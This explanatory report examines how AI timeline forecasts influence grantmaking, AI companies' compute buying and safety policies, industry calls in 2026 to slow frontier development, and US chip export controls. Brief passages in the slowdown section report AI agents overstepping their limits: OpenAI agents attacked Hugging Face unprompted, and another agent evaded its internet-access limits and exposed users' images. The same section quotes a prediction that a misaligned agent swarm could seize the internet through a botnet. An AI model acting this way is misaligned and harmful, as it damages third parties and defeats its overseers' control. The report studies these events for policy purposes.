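The critic's strongest point is that after a decade of grants, the burden of proof is on the recipients. His argument is weakest where it treats a lack of public proof as proof that forecasts don't help, since a small improvement in a large budget could justify the cost of forecasting and still go unnoticed. If forecasts made Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI safety do 1% more good, they would be worth $10 million a year. Nobody has measured the actual effect, which could also be zero or negative.

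### Why influence isn't benefit

A forecast can change a decision for the worse. One reader of the exchange suggested that the institute's advice might have weakened AI companies' safety policies, because superforecasters have tended to give very low estimates of extinction risk. Whether the reader is right depends on the size of that risk, which the forecasters were trying to estimate.

An accurate forecast can still lead a funder to support something harmful. Someone who believes that OpenAI has made AI more dangerous could accept that Karnofsky's forecast was sound and led to the $30 million grant, yet still consider the grant a mistake. The benchmark programme carried a similar risk. Open Philanthropy considered the objection that better tests might speed up dangerous AI, but decided that the benefits were greater. A critic later complained that at least two grants had gone to professors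 who were developing AI agents, including about $1 million to a group at Princeton for a software engineering benchmark.

The benefit also depends on what the money would otherwise have done. Suppose the tournament raised the chance of the $25 million programme from 60% to 80%, and a dollar spent on benchmarks did 30% more good than a dollar spent on the funder's next best option. The tournament's expected contribution would be 0.2 × $25 million × 0.3, equivalent to spending an extra $1.5 million on that next best option. If the benchmarks were no better than the alternative, the tournament would contribute nothing, even though it influenced the same amount of money.

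### Recording choices before and after

A funder could directly measure how forecasts influence its grant decisions by asking staff to record a choice before they see a forecast. Suppose Coefficient Giving commissions new forecasts relevant to 200 proposals. The investigator for each proposal first records the grant amount they intend to recommend and their reasons. Investigators for a randomly chosen half of the proposals then see the forecast. All the investigators reconsider and record a second amount.

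Only a random half of the investigators should see the forecast, because people change their minds anyway. If the average intended grant rises by $200,000 among investigators who see a forecast and by $50,000 among those who don't, the forecast's average effect is $150,000. The funder should also count both increases and decreases, because forecasts that raise half the grants and cut the other half could matter a great deal but leave the average unchanged.

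The first figures make the trial much more sensitive. If the funder compared only final approvals, with 100 proposals in each group and about half approved, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. Investigators would have to record their second figures before discussing the forecasts with one another. The forecasts would also have to be new to them, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of timelines that staff absorbed years ago.

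The funder could run the trial without breaching confidentiality by publishing the averages and keeping the proposals private. The trial would also cost little, because the investigators have to choose an amount anyway. Yet a researcher who runs a social science prediction platform and joined the 2026 exchange knew of no completed randomised trial that could settle such questions, though she was working on one.

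Testing whether the forecasts improved grant decisions would take longer. Two years later, outside reviewers could compare the grants that investigators first intended with the ones they finally recommended, without knowing which set came after the forecast. The reviewers would see how the funded projects turned out but could only guess about the rejected ones. To reduce the guesswork, the funder could identify the proposals that a forecast had moved just above or just below its minimum standard, fund a random half of each group and compare their results.

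## How AI companies use forecasts

AI companies risk far more money on forecasts than foundations do, mostly when they buy computing power. They have to order chips and data centres before they know how many customers will want to use them. Anthropic buys capacity 12–18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

### What an error of one year would cost

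In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast the risk of buying computing power based on a revenue forecast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion of computing power a year. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. If the growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the yearly computing bill.

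Anthropic therefore bought enough computing power for strong growth, but not for two more years of tenfold growth. In May, Amodei said the company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*). Revenue and usage instead grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, which he said was why Anthropic was short of computing power.

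An annualised rate of 80-fold means that revenue roughly tripled in three months. Tenfold yearly growth, the top of the planned range, would have multiplied it by about 1.8, so revenue ended the quarter about two-thirds above that level. Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, an annualised rate of about 4.4-fold, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's share prospectus. A planner who had extended the first quarter's rate would have expected $800 billion a year by December, but in the third quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year.

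Anthropic covered part of the shortage by renting computing power from a competitor, SpaceX. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic therefore needs to forecast demand only three months ahead, and renting too much would cost it at most about $3.75 billion. But SpaceX might end the deal just when computing power is scarcest.

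Most of Anthropic's contracts are less flexible. Reuters reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and would owe about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity. The fixed portion averages about $41 billion a year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against comparing the $518 billion with later estimates of around $800 billion, which include spending that Anthropic may never have to make. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Half that revenue would still cover the average fixed bill, though the payments may be uneven and the company has other costs.

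OpenAI has publicly changed its spending plans. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period, so the annual cut is roughly a third, less than the totals suggest.

### Buying too much and buying too little

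Amodei illustrated the trade-off with a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Every $1 of computing used to serve customers brings in $3, and whatever customers don't use goes to research. He gave the middle row of this table, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions.

| Demand | Computing for customers | Computing left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
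| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

An AI company that overestimates demand loses money but can train better models, while one that underestimates it makes a large profit but falls behind in research. Amodei concluded that profits in this industry come from underestimating demand.

Each additional $1 of computing capacity would bring in $3 if customers used it. Even if spare capacity were worthless, the company should therefore keep buying as long as the chance that customers would use the next $1 of capacity is above one in three. That means ordering enough to meet demand in two-thirds of cases, which is more than its median forecast. If spare capacity helps research, the company should order even more.

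This reasoning fails when a mistake could destroy the company. With a bill of $1 trillion and revenue of $800 billion, the company would be short $200 billion in one year, before paying staff. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. For orders that large, the pessimistic end of the forecast matters more than the median.

Amodei had a hunch that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he expected the industry to earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said that Anthropic was buying as if it expected this to take ten years. But a company that expects such AI in 2027 and could not survive a delay until 2028 has to buy cautiously, so outsiders can learn little about a company's AI timeline from the size of its orders.

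### Triggers instead of dates

Companies' safety policies mostly tie safeguards to a model's abilities rather than to dates. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies soon followed. The companies test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and promise stronger safeguards once a model shows one. People who disagree about when such an ability, called a capability trigger, will appear can still agree on what to do when it does. *Coordinated Pausing* applied the idea to the whole industry. If a model failed the tests, its developer and others would pause certain work, voluntarily or because the law required it, until they met agreed safety conditions.

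A company with a trigger still needs a growth forecast, because it takes time to build safeguards. Suppose a company decides that it needs new safeguards before its models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work. (The figure is invented.) If the safeguards take *b* months to build and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the company must start when the horizon is

160 × 2^(−*b*/*d*) hours.

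| Time needed to build safeguards | Start at, if horizons double every 4 months | Start at, if every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 1 year | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 2 years | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |

If the safeguards take a year to build and the company wrongly expects the slower growth, it will start work when its model is at 49 hours. The model will reach 160 hours about seven months later, with five months of work left, and the company must then hold it back or use it without the safeguards. If the company wrongly expects the faster growth, it will finish the safeguards nine months early, which wastes some money but is usually the less serious mistake.

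Infrequent testing makes the margin smaller. If the company tests its models every three months and horizons double every four months, the horizon can grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests. To be sure of starting by the time the horizon reaches 20 hours, the company would have to act on any result above 12 hours.

Writing the next set of rules takes time too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had set out only general thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise.

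### When a test can't settle the question

OpenAI has combined test results, forecasts and judgment in its decisions about cybersecurity. In December 2025 it reported that, in tests, its models' success rate on hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It forecast further gains and said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework that requires stronger safeguards.

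Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. This wasn't a forecast, because the model already existed. OpenAI used the same reasoning in August 2026, when it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the next level up. It paused internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls, and classified the model as Critical on September 1.

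A company that adds safeguards when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold could be acting on a probability of 1% or 40%. Acting on a low probability may be sensible. If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage by a model that had crossed the threshold, they are worth paying for at any probability above 1%. But unless the company states the minimum probability at which it acts, outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to each model.

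In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It said that it often could not tell from tests whether a model was above or below a threshold. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

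The argument about competitors is a forecast of the effects of a pause. Testing a model could not confirm it, and no one can score it unless a leading company pauses. The forecast was also convenient for Anthropic, which would have lost customers by pausing.

### The predictions behind the calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. A policy specialist who had spoken to them told Fortune (2026) that many wanted the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate pause. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good way to reduce the danger. They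 consider the claims uncertain but serious enough to justify preparations that would do little harm if the risk proved small.

Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

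He then predicted that within 6–12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also predicted that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if companies used that time for safety research. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

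The first prediction expires between March and September 2027, but it will be hard to score. If no such attack happens, the reason could be that AI was less capable than Amodei feared or that companies fixed the misalignment. The second prediction is also hard to score because it compares two futures, and only one will happen.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

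### What the companies did

| Date (2026) | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| October | Anthropic | Agreed to independent assessment by METR |
| November | Anthropic | Disclosed a delay of at least six weeks, to January, in training its next model, and a pause in the general release of new frontier models |
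| November | Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |

OpenAI's September pause followed several security incidents, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI was reacting to these incidents, whereas Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its training delay. Anthropic's decision is therefore more likely to have been based on a forecast.

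The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* notes that Anthropic's announcement followed METR's finding that AI was speeding up the company's progress. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on October 26, before METR's report came out, so the published report can't have caused the delay. The same post objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders can't check what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

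Amodei also asked Congress to require a wait of 60–90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted. The mathematician Olle Häggström called 14 days hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that nobody could stop AI after six more generations of models, so six waits would gain 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60–90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The proposed law could therefore provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic's rule could not.

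How much a waiting period would slow progress depends on how much AI contributes to that progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's current acceleration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Both could be right, in which case the same waiting period would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI.

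Pachocki instead proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could monitor their models better. One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Pachocki recommended combining several measures.

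### The case against an industry-wide slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If each company can fix its problems before release, a common limit would delay useful products for little gain. His argument is weaker against the danger that Amodei described, because models can cause harm before release. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and that one of the two models involved was still unreleased.

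American companies and officials also fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate suggests that the US could slow down modestly and stay ahead, but an error of a few months could reverse that conclusion.

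No common limit was in force by early December. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how anyone would enforce it.

### A claim of influence that outsiders can't check

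The Forecasting Research Institute says it has informed AI companies' safety policies, referring mostly to its work on biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, some of it in partnership with companies. The claim is plausible, because a company choosing safeguards needs to know how much each would reduce the risk.

But the institute's chief executive names no company, threshold or safeguard that changed. One critic replied that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the institute. Comparing published versions of a policy would not establish whether the institute influenced it, because they show what a company changed but rarely why. Anthropic's stated reasons for its February revision were unclear tests and less careful competitors, neither of which suggests the institute's influence.

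The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could check, without exposing confidential details, whether forecasts influence the companies' safety policies. If they could read dated drafts of a policy, they could report whether a threshold or safeguard changed after the company received a forecast, and whether the staff who changed it cited the forecast as a reason.

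## AGI timelines in national security and export controls

Developers train advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to these chips, which costs the companies sales. Whether the restrictions are worth that cost depends partly on when AI will become powerful enough to give one country a decisive military or economic advantage.

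### When tight controls pay off

Suppose the US government must decide at the start of 2027 whether to block chip sales to China. Blocking them costs American companies $20 billion a year in profit until decisive AI arrives or China can make enough good chips of its own, whichever comes first. The controls preserve an American lead worth $200 billion if decisive AI arrives while China is still short of chips, but nothing if China can already supply itself by then. All these figures are invented.

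| Decisive AI arrives | China can supply itself | Lost profit | Value of the lead | Net result of blocking sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2033 | $40 billion | $200 billion | +$160 billion |
| 2029 | 2028 | $20 billion | 0 | −$20 billion |
| 2037 | 2033 | $120 billion | 0 | −$120 billion |
| 2037 | 2040 | $200 billion | $200 billion | 0 |

If the government expects China to supply itself by 2033 and thinks decisive AI will arrive in either 2029 or 2037, it should block sales when the probability of 2029 is above 43%. If the lead were worth $1 trillion, the threshold would fall to 11%.

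Assessing the controls also requires a forecast of when China will be able to make its own advanced chips. In December 2024, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the leading ones. A month later, Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Time that a chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even huge investments into the ability to make advanced chips. Counting from the first controls in 2022, China would reach that point between 2027 and 2032. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, decisive AI could arrive while China is still short of chips. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects, it will almost certainly come too late for the controls to matter.

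Export controls can also bring forward the date when China becomes self-sufficient in chips, by giving Chinese companies a reason to invest. If controls moved that date from 2036 to 2033, and decisive AI arrived in 2034, the US might have done better to keep selling chips and cut China off shortly before decisive AI arrived. China would still have kept the chips it had already bought.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a US lead in computing power "buys us time", but that the US gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He was particularly worried that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would be slow to adopt American models.

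Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2025 that he had treated the arrival of transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility", but not as inevitable. Tetlock gave a range of 20–80% for this phrase. If the lead is worth $1 trillion, every probability in that range justifies blocking sales, but if it is worth $200 billion, only those above 43% do.

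### The October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell China advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. Its default was to refuse most applications. The rules also covered many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to plan military operations, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens. The bureau noted that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but none of the military uses it listed requires AGI.

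Buchanan's account gives AI a larger role. He credits a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on "scaling laws", the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. GPT-3, released that May, seemed to confirm it. A small group, including Buchanan, joined the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine who led in AI, though he says they couldn't prove it to anyone. He had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the US should worry less about data and more about computing power, so his account is more than hindsight.

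Yet Buchanan also says that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". These two claims are compatible, because someone can use scaling laws to predict that more computing power will make AI more useful to an army without predicting when AGI will arrive. He considers the controls worth having whether or not AGI is near.

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, was more candid about the public case for the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he recalled that the development of language models was a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling was the easiest use for people to understand. He said weapons designers didn't use chips on a scale that the controls would really affect. His interviewer guessed that such uses made up at most about 2% of the chips. The official reasons were true, but if that guess is right,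 they don't explain why the government restricted the rest.

Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, agrees with the participants. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes him saying that "the real cause" of the controls was the council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Outside government, CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* was already describing the rules in October 2022 as a policy on AI as well as on semiconductors.

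The forecast probably mattered less for the controls on chipmaking equipment than for those on AI chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Biden's team began work on equipment controls during the presidential transition and that the limits on AI chips extended that plan. The first Trump administration had already restricted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to limit equipment sales. Without the scaling forecast, the US would probably still have controlled equipment, but it might not have stopped AI chip sales to China.

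The forecast reached the White House mainly through the people hired there. Buchanan, Chhabra and several colleagues had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose scholars had proposed chip controls before 2021. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, names Open Philanthropy as a major CSET donor. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast may therefore have influenced export policy indirectly, by making AI a priority for a funder that later supported CSET. Nobody has shown that CSET's scholars would have reached different conclusions without that money.

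Other events affected the timing. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and officials wanted them in place before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made the controls more urgent but weren't the reason for them. In October, the NZ Herald reported that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seem more real to American officials.

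There is little sign that a particular AGI date affected any of this. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that Sullivan organised a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI race with China might unfold, possibly including the arrival of AGI. Officials therefore took the possibility seriously, but that doesn't show they would have written different rules if they had expected AGI later.

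### Closing the gaps

Nvidia responded to the controls by selling China the A800 and H800, chips modified to stay within the limits. The government banned both in October 2023. Commerce had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly as good as the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused. Buchanan now says that the 2022 rule should have used the 2023 test, which considers a chip's performance relative to its area. The mistake gave Chinese companies a year to buy chips that the government later decided were too powerful. Because the policy was meant to gain time, losing that year may matter as much as a one-year error in an AGI forecast.

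The official reasons for the controls changed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that China could use advanced AI models to improve its weapons and wanted to use them to surpass the American military. OpenAI had released ChatGPT since the previous rule, and Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that generative AI had changed officials' view of which technologies to restrict. Officials seem to have broadened their case because of what they saw AI do, and the agency still didn't need to predict when AGI would arrive.

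On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration extended the controls to most of the world. This "diffusion rule" exempted 18 allies and capped chip sales to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It also restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned. One aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries.

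AGI timelines were prominent in the debate over this rule. Allen, who supported it, argued that China didn't have five to ten years to build its own chip industry if AGI was on the horizon. Time linked the rule to two events of the previous month: OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on reasoning tests where no AI had previously scored above 5%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that beat every American open-source language model. These events may have strengthened officials' resolve to finish the rule, but they can't have started the work on it, because Axios had reported a plan for worldwide caps on December 18, before either release.

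The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, had found the same division in dozens of interviews in late 2024. Supporters of strict control often expected sudden breakthroughs soon, which would make even a brief delay to rivals valuable. Many supporters of wider sales thought AI would spread over decades, as electricity did, and that countries would therefore gain most by using it widely.

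A worldwide cap also costs more than a ban on sales to China. If it doubled the annual loss in the example to $40 billion, the threshold for blocking sales would rise from 43% to 67%, unless the cap also made China's shortage worse. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) warned that the caps, which also applied to friendly countries such as India and Israel, would give Chinese companies an opening.

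The rule never took full effect. Most companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025. That month, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

### Selling the H200

President Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In August it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that he would license the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the price. Brookings reports that China could receive at most half as many H200s as American customers bought, and that sellers had to check their customers to prevent military use. By late February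 2026 no H200s had reached China under the policy, because American security reviews and Chinese import rules were still delaying them.

Nothing suggests that the administration had come to expect AGI later. Former officials told The Wire China that export controls had become leverage in trade talks, and that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise. *Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard* (Miller, 2025) describes a dispute between officials who wanted tighter controls for national security and others who wanted American chipmakers to keep their market share. Sullivan pointed out that the administration's own AI plan still called for denying China the best chips. A forecast in a strategy paper may have little influence when a president is negotiating over trade.

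In June 2026, the same government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, which were among the most advanced AI. It had already loosened its policy on the chips that China could use to build its own advanced AI.

### If superintelligence isn't imminent

In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration, tried to match policies to eight possible futures. The eight come from combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing at full speed. Sullivan discussed these scenarios in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US*. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten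 controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as the government can enforce them.

How quickly other countries can copy AGI may matter as much as when it is first built. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) predicted that other countries would soon match any huge advance, by hacking and spying if their own research failed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Chip controls don't prevent this kind of learning, but a government could reduce it by limiting access to the models.

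Brookings replied in February that if superintelligence wasn't imminent, Trump was probably right to loosen the controls. The article came out two months after his decision, so it can't have influenced that decision. It combines a claim that AI progress had slowed with a separate argument about chip markets.

Brookings first claimed that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and was producing only modest gains. Its evidence was that leading models had become hard to tell apart and competed mainly on price, but models can resemble one another while all improving quickly. Brookings also treated better coding tools as useful applications rather than a step towards superintelligence, although developers can use them to speed up AI research.

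Later results contradict the claim. METR studied Anthropic over the months before and after the Brookings article and found that progress was speeding up, not levelling off. OpenAI's chief scientist also named computing power as a main cause of his company's acceleration in 2026, though he has an interest in saying so.

However, fast progress doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Someone could accept METR's findings and still expect decisive AI to arrive after China can make its own chips, and that timeline would also support looser controls. So Brookings could be right about the policy even though it was wrong about the plateau.

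The market argument is that if American companies can't sell to China, Chinese chipmakers will take their customers, use the revenue to improve, and eventually compete abroad. This argument doesn't depend on a plateau. Brookings' best evidence is GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on Chinese chips and, by its account, codes about as well as Anthropic's tools. The Carnegie Endowment mentions that earlier American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow.

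Chhabra thinks China would have built its own chip industry anyway. He argues that it decided to after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, and that in many industries it has bought foreign technology only until it could make its own. Brookings' own report on the H200 partly supports him, since China attached conditions to the imports to protect its drive for self-reliance. If selling chips to China doesn't change when it becomes self-sufficient, the sales earn money but don't prolong its dependence.

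China's progress so far is also a poor test of tight controls, because the controls had large gaps. Chinese companies legally bought H800s for a year and, according to Time, obtained thousands of restricted chips through smuggling. ChinaTalk's interviewer said exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. The costs of the controls are also uncertain. Nvidia's revenue from China nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. The company lost some potential growth in those years, but the controls didn't close the Chinese market to it.

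### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress was to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, a much larger response than export controls. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. Its recommendation included no date or probability for AGI's arrival, with or without the programme.

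Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already compared advanced AI to the Manhattan Project in a widely read memo that June, and he expected breakthroughs within a few years. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Ivanka Trump called the memo "excellent and important". The commission made the same comparison, which shows that the idea was popular but not that the commission relied on his forecast.

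To judge the proposal, Congress would have needed an estimate of when companies would reach AGI. The original Manhattan Project took about three years from 1942 to its first test. If companies will reach AGI within three years anyway, a government programme may start too late to help. If they need fifteen, it could bring AGI forward by years, but it would also leave less time for safety research. Congress would also have needed to consider how China might respond. In the missile gap, the US sped up its weapons programmes to match a Soviet build-up that had barely begun. A public race to AGI could similarly persuade China to start a programme it hadn't planned. The Cairo Review also warns that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might attack data centres or move against Taiwan.

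By the end of 2025 Congress had not created the programme. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose was to use AI, with government data and computers, to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI.

### Who gains from which timeline

| Group | Timeline that helps its case | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
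| Anthropic and OpenAI | Short | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Officials who designed the controls | Short | Vindication of their policy |
| Nvidia and makers of chip equipment | Long | Sales to China |
| Developers and investors who favour open models | Long | Freedom to release models worldwide |

Chhabra helped design the controls and now runs national security policy at Anthropic. In September 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the company expected transformative capabilities within three years. He suggested treating this forecast with some scepticism, but thought that even a 60% or 70% chance would have major implications for strategy. His account of 2022 is still useful, particularly his admission that the public case for the controls emphasised a minor use of the chips, since this weakens his own side's case.

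Nvidia's interests are more complicated than the table suggests. Short timelines strengthen the case for banning its sales to China, but they also encourage American companies to buy more of its chips. In its lobbying, the company has mostly avoided discussing timelines. It has argued that controls hand the market to China, that its chips are no more dangerous than commercial jets, and that there is no evidence of smuggling. The Wire China reports that the smuggling claim is increasingly hard to maintain.

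A legislator could ask each advocate which policy they would support if their AGI timeline were wrong. Buchanan has said he would keep the controls even if AGI were far away, so a better forecast wouldn't change his position. Brookings accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been close and only the US had the chips to reach it. A forecast could therefore change Brookings's recommendation if it also covered how soon China can make those chips itself.

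## Growth forecasts inside AI laws and thresholds

Some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. Legislators who set such a compute threshold are predicting how many models will cross it while the law is in force. They are also predicting that models above it will be more dangerous than models below it. They usually don't state either forecast.

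If computing power gets cheaper, a law meant for five companies may end up covering fifty. A law may also miss the dangerous models it was meant to catch if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

### Five thresholds

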